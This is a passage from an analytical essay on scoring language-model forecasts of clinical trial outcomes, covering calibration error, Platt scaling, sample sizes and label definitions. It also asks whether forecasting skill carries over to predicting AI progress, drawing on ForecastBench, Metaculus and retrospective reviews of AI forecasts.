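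All four language models underestimated the chance of completion on average, but their errors followed different patterns. The ECE is at least as large as the gap between the mean forecast and the overall frequency, and it equals that gap only if every bin is wrong in the same direction. Claude's mean forecast was 9.6 percentage points too low and its ECE was 0.096, so its forecasts were too low across their whole range. DeepSeek's mean forecast was 8 percentage points too low but its ECE was 0.219, so most of its error came from forecasts that were too extreme in both directions.

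DeepSeek answered exactly 0 or 100 for 85% of the trials. Even if its other forecasts were no better than saying 50%, more than a fifth of these certain answers must have been wrong to produce a Brier score of 0.223. Its log loss would be infinite, because a single event that happens after a forecast of 0% makes it so. Its answers were also unstable, jumping between 0 and 100 on 21% of 150 trials when Fezzi ran the same prompts six times. Averaging several runs would probably have made its probabilities more sensible at little cost.

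The recalibration in the table is Platt scaling, which multiplies a forecast's log odds by one number, adds another, and converts the result back to a probability. A forecast of 80%, for example, has odds of 4 to 1, so its log odds are the logarithm of 4. A multiplier below 1 makes extreme forecasts more moderate, while the added number moves all forecasts up or down. Since forecasts of 0% and 100% have infinite log odds, the audit first changed them to 0.5% and 99.5%. It then fitted the two numbers on half of the trials, applied them to the other half, and repeated this with the halves swapped.

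The fall in the Brier score after Platt scaling is roughly the reliability term, and the difference between the new score and 0.185 is roughly the resolution. On these estimates, DeepSeek separated the trials slightly better than XGBoost did but lost the advantage through miscalibration. Claude was less well calibrated than GPT-5.5 or Gemini but led because its resolution was much higher.

Platt scaling would probably help less in practice. Both halves of the test set came from the same period, so the fitted curve reflected that period's 75.4% completion rate. A curve fitted to older trials would have reflected a rate nearer 84.2%. Using the wrong constant worsened the score by 0.008, almost as much as recalibration improved Claude's.

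A better Brier score does not always come with a better ECE, as *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) notes in a study of combined forecasts. For GPT-5.5 without enrolment, for example, Platt scaling improved the Brier score from 0.142 to 0.137 but raised the ECE from 0.061 to 0.072. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), the system with the best Brier score had about twice the calibration error of the best-calibrated systems.

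### When stricter labels change the winner

Fezzi also scored the same forecasts after removing some of the stopped trials. The first figure in each cell is the original Brier score and the second is the score after Platt scaling:

| Forecaster | All stopped trials (75.4% completed) | Without enrolment, administrative or sponsor stops (88.1%) | Only efficacy or futility stops (94.1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
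| Constant at the training rate | 0.193 | 0.106 | 0.057 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.101 / 0.091 | 0.099 / 0.068 | 0.089 / 0.041 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.129 / 0.123 | 0.111 / 0.081 | 0.095 / 0.052 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.130 / 0.125 | 0.112 / 0.082 | 0.096 / 0.049 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.223 / 0.148 | 0.218 / 0.095 | 0.201 / 0.055 |

Under the strictest definition, every language model's original forecasts did worse than the constant forecast, which uses no information about individual trials. Claude's AUC was 0.931, higher than on the full set, but its Brier score was more than 50% higher than the constant forecast's.

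This comparison is a little unfair to the models, because they were asked whether each trial would be completed, but the scoring leaves out trials that stopped because of poor enrolment. A model might sensibly have given a trial a 70% chance of completion because it seemed likely to struggle with enrolment. If that trial finished, the forecast still adds a squared error of 0.09, which is more than the constant forecast's average.

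After Platt scaling, all four models beat the constant forecast, but DeepSeek's improvement over it means little. The scaling was fitted to the test trials, so it adjusted for their new completion rate, while the constant was set to the training rate of 97.5%. A constant forecast of 94.1% would have scored 0.056, almost the same as DeepSeek's 0.055. Only 32 stopped trials remained under this definition, so small differences between the other models are not reliable either.

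Wrong labels cause a similar problem. If 5% of labels are wrong at random, events with a true chance of 95% will appear to happen only 90.5% of the time, and an accurate forecaster will look overconfident. Paleka and colleagues show that a forecaster can then get a better logarithmic score by avoiding extreme probabilities than by stating the true ones. This matters for large, automatically labeled datasets, where the error rate may be higher than 5%.

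### The missing evidence on unseen results

For the trials that ended after the models' training cutoffs, Fezzi reports AUCs but no Brier scores or ECEs, even in the appendix. The forecasts are public, so anyone could calculate both.

Claude's results on the 136 later trials would probably be much worse than on the main set. Its AUC on the later trials was 0.722. On the main set, XGBoost with enrolment and DeepSeek without it both had an AUC of 0.716, and their skill scores after recalibration were 16% and 13%. Claude's skill score on the later trials might be similar, compared with 46% on the main set before recalibration. Its calibration could be worse too, because extreme forecasts are justified for trials a model has memorized, but equally extreme forecasts for other trials would be overconfident.

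CT Open does not fill the gap, because Wang and colleagues score only the answer each model chose. Two leaderboards from Wizwand, a website that collects benchmark results, do list Brier scores for a trial predictor built on BioBERT, a language model trained on biomedical text:

| Forecaster | Phase 2 Brier score | Phase 2 log loss | Phase 3 Brier score | Phase 3 log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioBERT-based model | 0.238 | 0.956 | 0.155 | 0.634 |
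| Dataset benchmark | 0.218 | 0.629 | 0.170 | 0.530 |
| Industry benchmark | 0.408 | 1.034 | 0.247 | 0.687 |

Wizwand's *Trial outcome prediction on Phase 2* and *Trial Outcome Prediction on Phase 3 trials* do not define the two benchmarks, but the scores suggest that both are constant forecasts. The dataset scores match a constant forecast at the success rate if about 68% of the phase 2 trials and 78% of the phase 3 trials succeeded. The industry scores match constant forecasts of about 25% for phase 2 and 50% for phase 3.

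The model therefore did worse than a constant forecast in phase 2. In phase 3 it had a better Brier score but a worse log loss, which usually means a few very confident forecasts were wrong. The industry benchmark shows how badly a base rate from a different population of trials can do. Wizwand does not indicate whether the results were unpublished when the model made its forecasts.

Another approach is to let a model decline to answer when it is unsure. In *Uncertainty Quantification on Clinical Trial Outcome Prediction*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2024) used HINT's forecast only if the probability of either success or failure exceeded a threshold. They used trials with known outcomes to choose a threshold meant to keep the error rate among answered trials below a set limit. In phase 3, HINT answered 71% of the trials and its accuracy rose from 72% to 81%. In phase 2, it answered 54% and its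 accuracy rose from 60% to 70%.

This shows that HINT was right more often when it was more confident, but not that its probabilities were correct. If its 90% forecasts came true 75% of the time and its 60% forecasts 55% of the time, leaving out the 60% forecasts would still raise its accuracy. The reported measures are accuracy, F1, AUC and PR-AUC, none of which tests calibration. This version also gave the failed Entresto trial a 28.7% chance of success, compared with 47.6% in the original HINT paper. One failure isn't enough to tell which forecast was better, but the 19-point gap between two versions of the same model is a reason not to take either literally.

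No one appears to have published a Brier score or reliability curve for an AI system on trial results that were certainly unpublished when it made its forecasts. The studies of cancer experts scored their probability forecasts for ongoing trials, so the best evidence about calibration on unseen trial results comes from human forecasters.

### Why perfect calibration does not give an ECE of zero

Chance makes even a perfectly calibrated forecaster look somewhat miscalibrated, as with the ten trials in the opening example. The ECE counts a gap as error whether the observed rate is above or below the forecast, so gaps due to chance do not cancel out across bins.

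A perfectly calibrated forecaster whose probabilities are spread evenly over ten bins would have an average ECE of about 0.04 on 675 trials, 0.09 on 136 and 0.15 on 43. Claude's ECE of 0.096 on the main set is therefore evidence of miscalibration. On the 43 trials that ended after its own cutoff, an ECE of 0.096 would be lower than a perfectly calibrated forecaster's average.

The bias also favours forecasters who use few different probabilities. Someone who always gave the correct rate of 75.4% would have an average ECE of only 0.013 on 675 trials, because all the forecasts would be in one large bin. Without enrolment, DeepSeek's ECE after Platt scaling was also 0.013, compared with 0.031 for Claude. This is only weak evidence that DeepSeek was better calibrated, because it tends to answer 0 or 100, and those answers remain in a few large bins after recalibration.

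Murphy's reliability term has the same problem. *Simulations evaluating resampling methods for causal discovery* (2019) cites both a proof by Ferro and Fricker that the standard decomposition is biased and a corrected version that reduces the bias. Using fewer, wider bins also helps, but can hide real errors. If forecasts of 62% are too low and forecasts of 68% are too high, the errors may cancel inside a single bin.

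A tester can use simulation to estimate how much chance affects the expected calibration error (ECE). For each trial, a computer draws an artificial outcome using the forecaster's own probability, so the forecaster is perfectly calibrated for the simulated outcomes by construction. Repeating this thousands of times gives the range of ECEs that chance alone would produce, and the tester can compare the real ECE with that range.

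### How many trials a test needs

Suppose a forecaster gives many trials a 70% chance when the true chance is 65%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this error at the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs about (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.7 × 0.3 / 0.05² trials, or 660. The number grows quickly as the error shrinks:

| Error in forecasts of 70% | Independent trials needed |
|---|---|
| 10 percentage points | 165 |
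| 5 percentage points | 660 |
| 2 percentage points | 4,100 |

All 660 of these trials must have forecasts of about 70%. At the pace of April and May 2026, phase 3 trials would produce about 210 clear results a year, so collecting 660 would take more than three years even if every forecast were 70%. An error in the average forecast is easier to detect because every trial counts towards it. Claude's average forecast was off by 9.6 points on 675 trials, almost six times what chance would typically produce.

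Nechepurenko and Shuvalov estimate that it takes about 350 predictions to detect that a forecaster's Brier score is 0.02 better than a market's, and about 1,400 to detect an advantage of 0.01. They assume that the forecasts differ from the market's by 15 percentage points and that about half the events happen. The model rankings in their paper come from simulated forecasts, so they are not evidence about real models.

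CT Open's Summer 2025 set has 857 questions, but they come from only 240 trials, and the answers within a trial are related. The set is therefore less able to detect a calibration error than 857 independent questions, which would probably be enough to detect a 5-point error if all the forecasts were near 70%. The usual correction divides the number of questions by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the average number of questions per trial and *r* is the correlation between their outcomes. Here *m* is 3.57, so if *r* is 0.5, the divisor is 2.29 and the 857 questions are equivalent to about 375 independent ones.

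The correlation of 0.5 is an assumption. A correlation of 0.2 would leave about 566 effective questions, and 1 would leave 240, one for each trial. With the 375 left by a correlation of 0.5, the smallest error a tester could detect with 80% power rises from 4.4 to 6.6 percentage points. Wang and colleagues calculate their confidence intervals with a hierarchical bootstrap, which can account for the correlation by resampling whole trials along with the questions inside them.

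Different trials can also be related. In Fezzi's audit, a simple text model did noticeably better when it could learn from other trials in the same drug programme. Drugs from different companies may share a target, and if that target doesn't matter for the disease, they will probably all fail.

Suppose ten trials test drugs with the same target, and all succeed if the target matters and all fail if it doesn't. If there is a 70% chance that the target matters, 70% is the correct forecast for each trial. But because the ten trials provide only one independent outcome, the observed success rate will be either 100% or 0%, and the forecaster will look badly miscalibrated either way.

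Real correlations are weaker, but they still reduce the effective sample size. If CT Open's 240 trials came in groups of three with related drugs, and questions from different trials in a group had a correlation of 0.1, the effective number of questions would fall from 375 to about 286. A tester could allow for this by resampling whole drug classes when calculating confidence intervals, and could also report how many classes the test covers.

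Shared outcomes can also put a worse forecaster at the top of a leaderboard, a problem Paleka and colleagues describe for forecasting contests in general. In the example with ten trials, a bold forecaster who gives every trial a 100% chance of success has an expected Brier score of 0.30, while the forecaster who correctly says 70% has 0.21, but the bold forecaster still wins 70% of the time. If many contestants make different bold bets, one of them will probably finish first, and only further rounds with other drug classes can show that the win was luck.

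## Whether skill at trials carries over to forecasting AI progress

Even if a language model were well calibrated on several hundred trials with unannounced results, we would still need a reason to trust its forecast of when AI systems will be able to run a company. Alexander (2026) argues in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now match the best humans on ordinary questions, and that the next task is to learn how their performance declines on other kinds of questions. AI progress is one of his main examples of a subject where their performance seems to decline.

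### Three things that might carry over

The ranking of forecasters carries over if the systems that forecast trials best also forecast AI progress best. To test this, a researcher would score many systems on both subjects and calculate the correlation between the two scores. A high correlation would not be enough, because newer and larger models tend to do better at almost everything. The trial scores would also have to predict the AI progress scores better than scores on another subject, such as politics, do.

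A calibration curve carries over if a system makes the same errors on both subjects. If only 70% of its 80% forecasts come true on trials, the same should happen on AI questions. One can test this by fitting a recalibration curve to the trial forecasts, applying it unchanged to the AI forecasts and checking whether their Brier score improves. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of results from Metaculus, reports that recalibrating forecasts with Platt scaling improved AI systems' Brier scores on yes-or-no questions by 0.016. Those questions mixed many subjects, though, so the result doesn't show whether a curve fitted on one subject improves forecasts on another.

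A method carries over if it improves forecasts of both trial outcomes and AI progress, even if the probabilities need different corrections for each subject. One candidate is to start from a base rate and then adjust for the details of the case. A researcher could test this by telling randomly chosen copies of a model to use the method, giving the other copies no such instruction, and comparing the improvement on each subject.

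No published study seems to score the same AI systems separately on forecasts of clinical trials and of AI progress. The forecasts needed for a rough comparison may already exist, because Metaculus runs a benchmark, FutureEval, in which AI systems forecast on questions about health, science and AI itself. But the leaderboard on Metaculus' *Measuring the forecasting accuracy of AI* gives each model a single score across all subjects.

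### How the two kinds of question differ

| | Clinical trials | AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| Precedents | Thousands of past trials, sorted by phase and disease | A few years of benchmark scores, and nothing comparable for many important events |
| Stability | About half of phase 3 programmes reached approval throughout two decades | The pace rose after 2024 and may be rising again |
| Horizon | As little as three months | Often one to six years |
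| Resolution | The sponsor names the endpoint beforehand | Benchmarks reach their ceiling, and measures of the same ability disagree |
| Effect of the forecast | Small if testers keep forecasts secret | Forecasts can influence investment and regulation |

The most important difference is probably stability. No single report could move a trial forecaster's base rate as far as one estimate moved the AI forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). Its forecasters predicted when an AI system will make human AI researchers unnecessary. In August, the most bullish of them gave a 50% chance that this would happen before 2029. By November, they all thought it would probably happen in 2027, because METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past.

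AI questions also take longer to settle. In 2019, Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, commissioned 111 questions about AI progress with horizons from six months to more than six years. By June 2023, only 69 had resolved unambiguously. One quarterly test set in CT Open covered more than three times that many trials.

It may be unclear whether a forecast of AI progress was right even after its date has passed. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of a human expert's work, that the model completes about half the time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes the author's January forecast that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with 15 and 40 hours as the 20th and 80th percentiles. The next leading model had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That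 interval contains everything between Cotra's two percentiles, so a measurement this imprecise could not show whether her forecast had come true.

Different measures of AI progress can disagree by even more. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) reports that time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured on its own internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. Whether the EMERGE trial succeeded also depended on the definition of success, but at least its sponsors had named one definition as primary.

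Forecasts of AI progress may also change what they predict. Lifland and colleagues assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development, but an alarming forecast might persuade a government to do so.

Astral Codex Ten suggests that chance may play a smaller part in some AI questions than in trials. Someone who fully understood AI and economics might be able to work out whether human-level AI is within easy reach, so the right forecast could be close to 0% or 100%. Someone who knew exactly how well a drug works still couldn't be sure of a trial's result, because it depends partly on luck. A forecaster who had learned from trials to avoid extreme probabilities would then be too cautious about AI. But for now caution may be right for AI too, because nobody understands AI and economics that well.

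### When an 80% forecast should become 47%

A forecaster can judge evidence perfectly and still be badly wrong after moving to a new subject. Suppose 75% of the trials in some group succeed, and the forecaster correctly gives one of them an 80% chance. The evidence about that trial multiplied its odds of success by 4/3, from 3:1 to 4:1.

Now suppose the forecaster has equally strong evidence about an AI question drawn from a group in which only 40% of answers are yes. The starting odds are 2 to 3. Multiplying them by 4/3 gives 8 to 9, or a probability of 47%. A forecaster who still says 80% is 33 percentage points too high and has an expected Brier score of 0.36, compared with 0.25 for a forecast of 47%.

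The same correction applies to every forecast. Odds of 3 to 1 are 4.5 times as high as odds of 2 to 3, so each forecast's odds must be divided by 4.5:

| Correct forecast where 75% succeed | Correct forecast where 40% succeed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 18% |
| 75% | 40% |
| 80% | 47% |
| 90% | 67% |
| 95% | 81% |

Success rates can differ between datasets even within medicine. The phase 3 test sets in the two versions of the TOP dataset had success rates of 40% and 75%.

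Part of a calibration curve fitted to trial forecasts might also apply to forecasts of AI progress. Platt scaling multiplies the log odds by one number and adds another. Dividing the odds by 4.5 changes only the number added. The multiplier corrects for treating evidence as stronger or weaker than it is, so it could stay the same if the forecaster misjudges evidence in the same way on both subjects.

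Choosing the added number requires a base rate for AI questions, which depends partly on the thresholds question writers choose. Fewer answers will be yes if they ask whether a model will score 90% on a test by December than if they ask whether it will score 50%. The assumption of equally strong evidence may also fail. Forecasters can use a phase 2 result to see how the same drug worked in similar patients, but many AI questions lack such direct evidence.

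### The same systems on different subjects

*Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) gives Brier scores by subject for 12 language models on Metaculus questions from 2024. All 12 did worse on science and technology (average 0.224) than on healthcare and biology (average 0.154). The two groups of questions may have had different base rates, so the gap does not prove that the models knew less about technology.

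The ranking of the models carried over better. Across the 12 models, the rank correlation between healthcare scores and science and technology scores is 0.84, where 1 would mean an identical order. Politics scores predict the science and technology ranking less well, with a correlation of 0.64. Healthcare scores do not predict the ranking in arts and recreation, where the correlation is −0.19.

We would expect this pattern if skill carried over, but the evidence is weak. With only 31 healthcare questions and 16 arts questions, chance could explain much of the difference between these correlations. Some healthcare questions, such as what share of flu samples would be influenza A, also had little in common with predicting a phase 3 result, and not all the science questions were about AI.

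Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, tested four models on 25 questions in each of six subjects. On average, the models were right 85% of the time on geopolitics, 68% on technology and 47% on finance. Adding news articles from before each question's creation date raised accuracy on finance to 59% but lowered it to 58% on technology. With so few questions, neither change is firm evidence, but the results suggest that a tester who found that giving models recent news improved trial forecasts could not assume it would also improve forecasts about AI.

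The calibration figures in the same study are harder to use. GPT-4.1 was right on 88% of the geopolitics questions but had a Brier score of 0.40. A model whose probabilities agree with its yes-or-no answers cannot score worse than 0.34 at that accuracy. The study therefore probably scored some of the model's confidence in "no" as a probability of "yes".

Forecasting accuracy can depend on a question's form as well as its subject. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year earlier that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Questions about a trial's endpoint are usually not conditional, but many of the AI questions that matter to governments are, because they ask what would happen under a proposed law.

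### ForecastBench and its critics

ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. For the leading system, from Cassi AI, the p-value for a difference was 0.41. Failing to find a difference doesn't show that there is none, and the institute describes the results as more consistent with parity than with AI being ahead.

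Half of the questions are dataset questions, which a program generates from records such as share prices and economic statistics. The other half are market questions from forecasting platforms, and many of these concern one-off events. Trials resemble the dataset questions because there is a long record of similar cases, while AI progress is more like the one-off events. AI systems matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May, and by July one had overtaken them on market questions. Taken at face value, this suggests that AI systems learn to forecast well with scarce data soon after they can do so with plentiful data.

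Forecasters on the market questions also see a recent market price, which is a large complication. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was given, and that nobody has established how far the leading systems also follow the market. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but its objection is easy to check.

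*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) used ForecastBench's published data to compare forecasts with market prices. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market price, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. This comparison is slightly unfair to the forecasters, because it uses the price on the day forecasts were due, and the price they had seen was ten days older. But by a simpler count, 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard did no better than they would have by copying the older price.

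The most useful figures for the question of transfer come from ForecastBench's own baseline models, which forecast the same questions with and without the price:

| Forecaster | Score on market questions (higher is better) |
|---|---|
| Always says 50% | 50 |
| Baseline models without the price | 51.5 |
| Baseline models with the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price shown | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
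| Cassi AI | 76.6 |

Without the market price, the baseline models did barely better than a coin toss on these questions. The superforecasters also saw the prices, and both they and Cassi appear to have added some information beyond them. Still, a good score on one-off questions with a market price is poor evidence of skill at forecasting an AI question without one.

The human baseline is also weak. The superforecasters made their forecasts once, in July 2024, and mostly alone, whereas Good Judgment says they normally discuss and update them. Hatch adds in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* that the newer AI systems have not answered any of the questions the superforecasters answered. The comparison therefore depends on a statistical adjustment for question difficulty, which the institute concedes becomes less reliable over time.

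Metaculus avoids this problem by asking people and AI systems the same questions at the same time. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a gap well within what chance could produce. The professionals' lead had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. An AI system also won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). The best AI systems therefore appear to match professional forecasters on a mixture of subjects, regardless of ForecastBench's faults.

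Matching superforecasters would be less impressive on AI progress, because they have forecast it badly. Alexander writes that in the summer of 2026, top human forecasters and AI forecasters both gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics, by the end of the year. In September, OpenAI published an AI system's solution to one of them.

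### Forecasting the results of AI research

Some AI questions look much more like clinical trials. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can forecast how the training of other models will go. The forecaster saw the first 20% of each of 682 real training runs, along with the run's settings, a description and the code, and predicted the rest of the curve. This is like predicting how a trial will end from the first fifth of its data.

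Forecasts were scored on a scale where repeating the last observed value gets 0 and a perfect forecast gets 1. On loss curves, which show a model's errors falling fairly smoothly during training, the best language model scored 0.66 and the best curve-fitting program scored 0.62. The language model's advantage was larger on reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards and the curves are much noisier. The best language model scored 0.43 there, and the best curve-fitting program scored 0.13. Claude Opus 5's score fell to 0.31 on runs that hobbyists and other outsiders had logged only sparsely.

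Seeing related runs reduced the models' error on loss curves by 39%, while a code sandbox and a literature search added little. The results of similar trials usually helped language models in CT Open too, though by less. This is fairly direct evidence that learning from close precedents works on both subjects. No forecaster could reliably identify the runs that would fail, and GPT-4 had similar difficulty identifying trials that failed. Zhao and colleagues mainly scored each forecast's middle estimate, so these results concern accuracy more than calibration.

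*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) comes even closer to a trial. Six AI models each read seven recent papers on language processing and proposed small experiments. Before any experiment ran, the model that proposed it specified a statistic and a threshold, which is nearly the same as a primary endpoint, and gave a probability that the result would pass. A separate AI agent then ran all 415 experiments, including the ones their proposers thought least promising.

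The models' forecasts had a Brier score of 0.192, compared with 0.240 for a base rate taken from the experiments on the other papers. A fresh copy of each model, which saw only the paper and the five proposals, did about as well as the copy that had designed the experiments, so the designing copy's extra reading did not measurably improve its forecasts.

| Model | Results that passed | Brier score | Constant forecast at that rate | Average forecast |
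|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 20% | 0.120 | 0.160 | Too high |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 30% | 0.169 | 0.210 | Too high |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 38% | 0.189 | 0.236 | Too high |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 48% | 0.199 | 0.250 | Too low |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 55% | 0.222 | 0.248 | Too low |
| GPT-6 Luna | 29% | 0.251 | 0.206 | Too high |

GPT-6 Astra has the best Brier score partly because it set itself strict tests that usually failed, which made the outcomes easier to predict. When scores are measured against a constant forecast, it was only slightly ahead of GPT-6.1 Sol, Muse Spark and Claude Opus. The two Claude models were too pessimistic about their own experiments, whereas human investigators tend to be too optimistic about their own trials.

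Fezzi's audit of cancer trials also tested Claude Opus 5.5, whose average forecast of completion was almost ten percentage points too low. Its forecasts therefore erred in the same direction on trials and on AI experiments. This comes closest to a direct observation of a calibration error carrying over, but it is weak evidence. All four models in the audit gave forecasts that were too low, so the choice of questions may have caused the error, and a single model's errors on the two tasks would match in direction half the time by chance.

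One study concerned a question that was both a randomised trial and a test of AI. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to forecast a trial of whether language models help novices with laboratory work. The figures are the median forecasts of how many novices would complete all three main tasks:

| Forecasters | Internet only | Internet and language models |
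|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 | 12% | 27% |
| **Result** | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The superforecasters came closest and the virologists did worst, which fits the idea that general forecasting skill can matter more than knowledge of the subject. But the differences between the groups were not statistically significant, and all the forecasts were about one trial. The trial's results were also imprecise. With 153 participants, rates of 6.6% and 5.2% mean about five people in one group and four in the other, so the true rate in either group could plausibly have been 12%. The overall forecast of 27% was too high for this imprecision to explain.

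These forecasters expected too much of AI. On most other questions about AI in the same period, the error went the other way.

### The record on AI progress

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it by less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

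| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
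| Work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| AI solves an unsolved problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 (AI researchers) | OpenAI published an AI system's solution to one in September 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for both benchmarks were higher than most but still far too low. He probably overestimated revenue, predicting $225 billion by the end of 2026. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now.

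The forecasts in the table are single best guesses, so they do not show how well calibrated the forecasters were. Todd also gave ranges, and the outcomes fell inside them for three of his five formal forecasts. Five forecasts are too few to judge his calibration, particularly as both misses were in the same direction.

He attributes the errors to a reference class problem. In early 2025, AI had been improving faster for about a year, and he could not tell whether this would last, so his forecasts were often halfway between the faster trend and the older one. The faster trend continued. Cotra made a similar compromise in January 2026. She started from the long-run trend, which implied a time horizon of a little under 20 hours by December, and raised her forecast to 24 hours in case the recent pace persisted. By March she thought this was much too conservative.

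A single misjudgement about the pace of AI progress can therefore make dozens of forecasts wrong. The questions on benchmarks, revenue and mathematics all depend partly on that pace, just as ten trials of drugs with the same target all depend on whether that target affects the disease. Todd's long list may therefore contain only one or two independent outcomes. If progress had slowed in 2025, the same forecasters might now look too optimistic on nearly every question.

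Some forecasters did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines a survey that asked for predictions of benchmark scores at the end of 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. On OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, the forecasters expected 60% and the result was 72.6%. Their worst error was on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, where they were 20 percentage points too low. Epoch AI considers most of these forecasts pretty good. Todd, however, said his forecast of 32% on FrontierMath for a year later was above average, which is hard to reconcile with these results unless the two surveys reached very different people.

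### How much might carry over

The case for partial transfer is strongest for questions built like trials. Kanke's experiments had an endpoint fixed in advance and a measurable base rate, and they ended quickly. Most of the models had some skill at forecasting them. Judging whether a proposed effect is large enough for a test to detect would help with either subject, as would looking for close precedents. If a system had done both well on trials with unpublished results, it would be reasonable to prefer its forecasts of an AI experiment to those of a system that had failed. Its probabilities would still need a base rate from AI experiments before anyone took them literally.

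The case against transfer is strongest for forecasts of the pace of AI progress, and the main evidence is the record of superforecasters. They became known for giving good probabilities on large numbers of short-term questions, which is what a language model would have to do in a test on clinical trial outcomes. If Todd is right, they did worse on AI progress than AI experts with no such record, the reverse of what the two groups' general records would have predicted.

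Skill at forecasting AI can also fail to carry over to other subjects. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that some people forecast AI capabilities well by taking exponential trends seriously, but that their predictions about politics and culture mostly failed. A forecaster who extended every trend would have done well on AI benchmarks and poorly on drug trials, because promising phase 2 results often shrink in phase 3.

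Testing forecasters on more trials would not resolve this objection. Forecasting AI progress was mostly a matter of noticing that the base rate had changed. Phase 3 success rates have hardly moved in twenty years, so a forecaster can do well on a thousand trials without noticing any such change.

Both cases can be right, since they concern different questions. But even if the favourable one is right, it is quicker to test forecasters of AI experiments on AI experiments than to use trials as a substitute. Kanke evaluated the models over three days in October, and proposing and running five experiments cost about $15 to $24. At the pace of spring 2026, phase 3 trials would need about two years to produce as many clear results. Trials have the advantage that people outside AI measure and report the outcomes, while models wrote, ran and audited Kanke's experiments. A substitute would be most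 valuable for forecasts of the pace of progress, but neither kind of test includes what forecasters got wrong about it.
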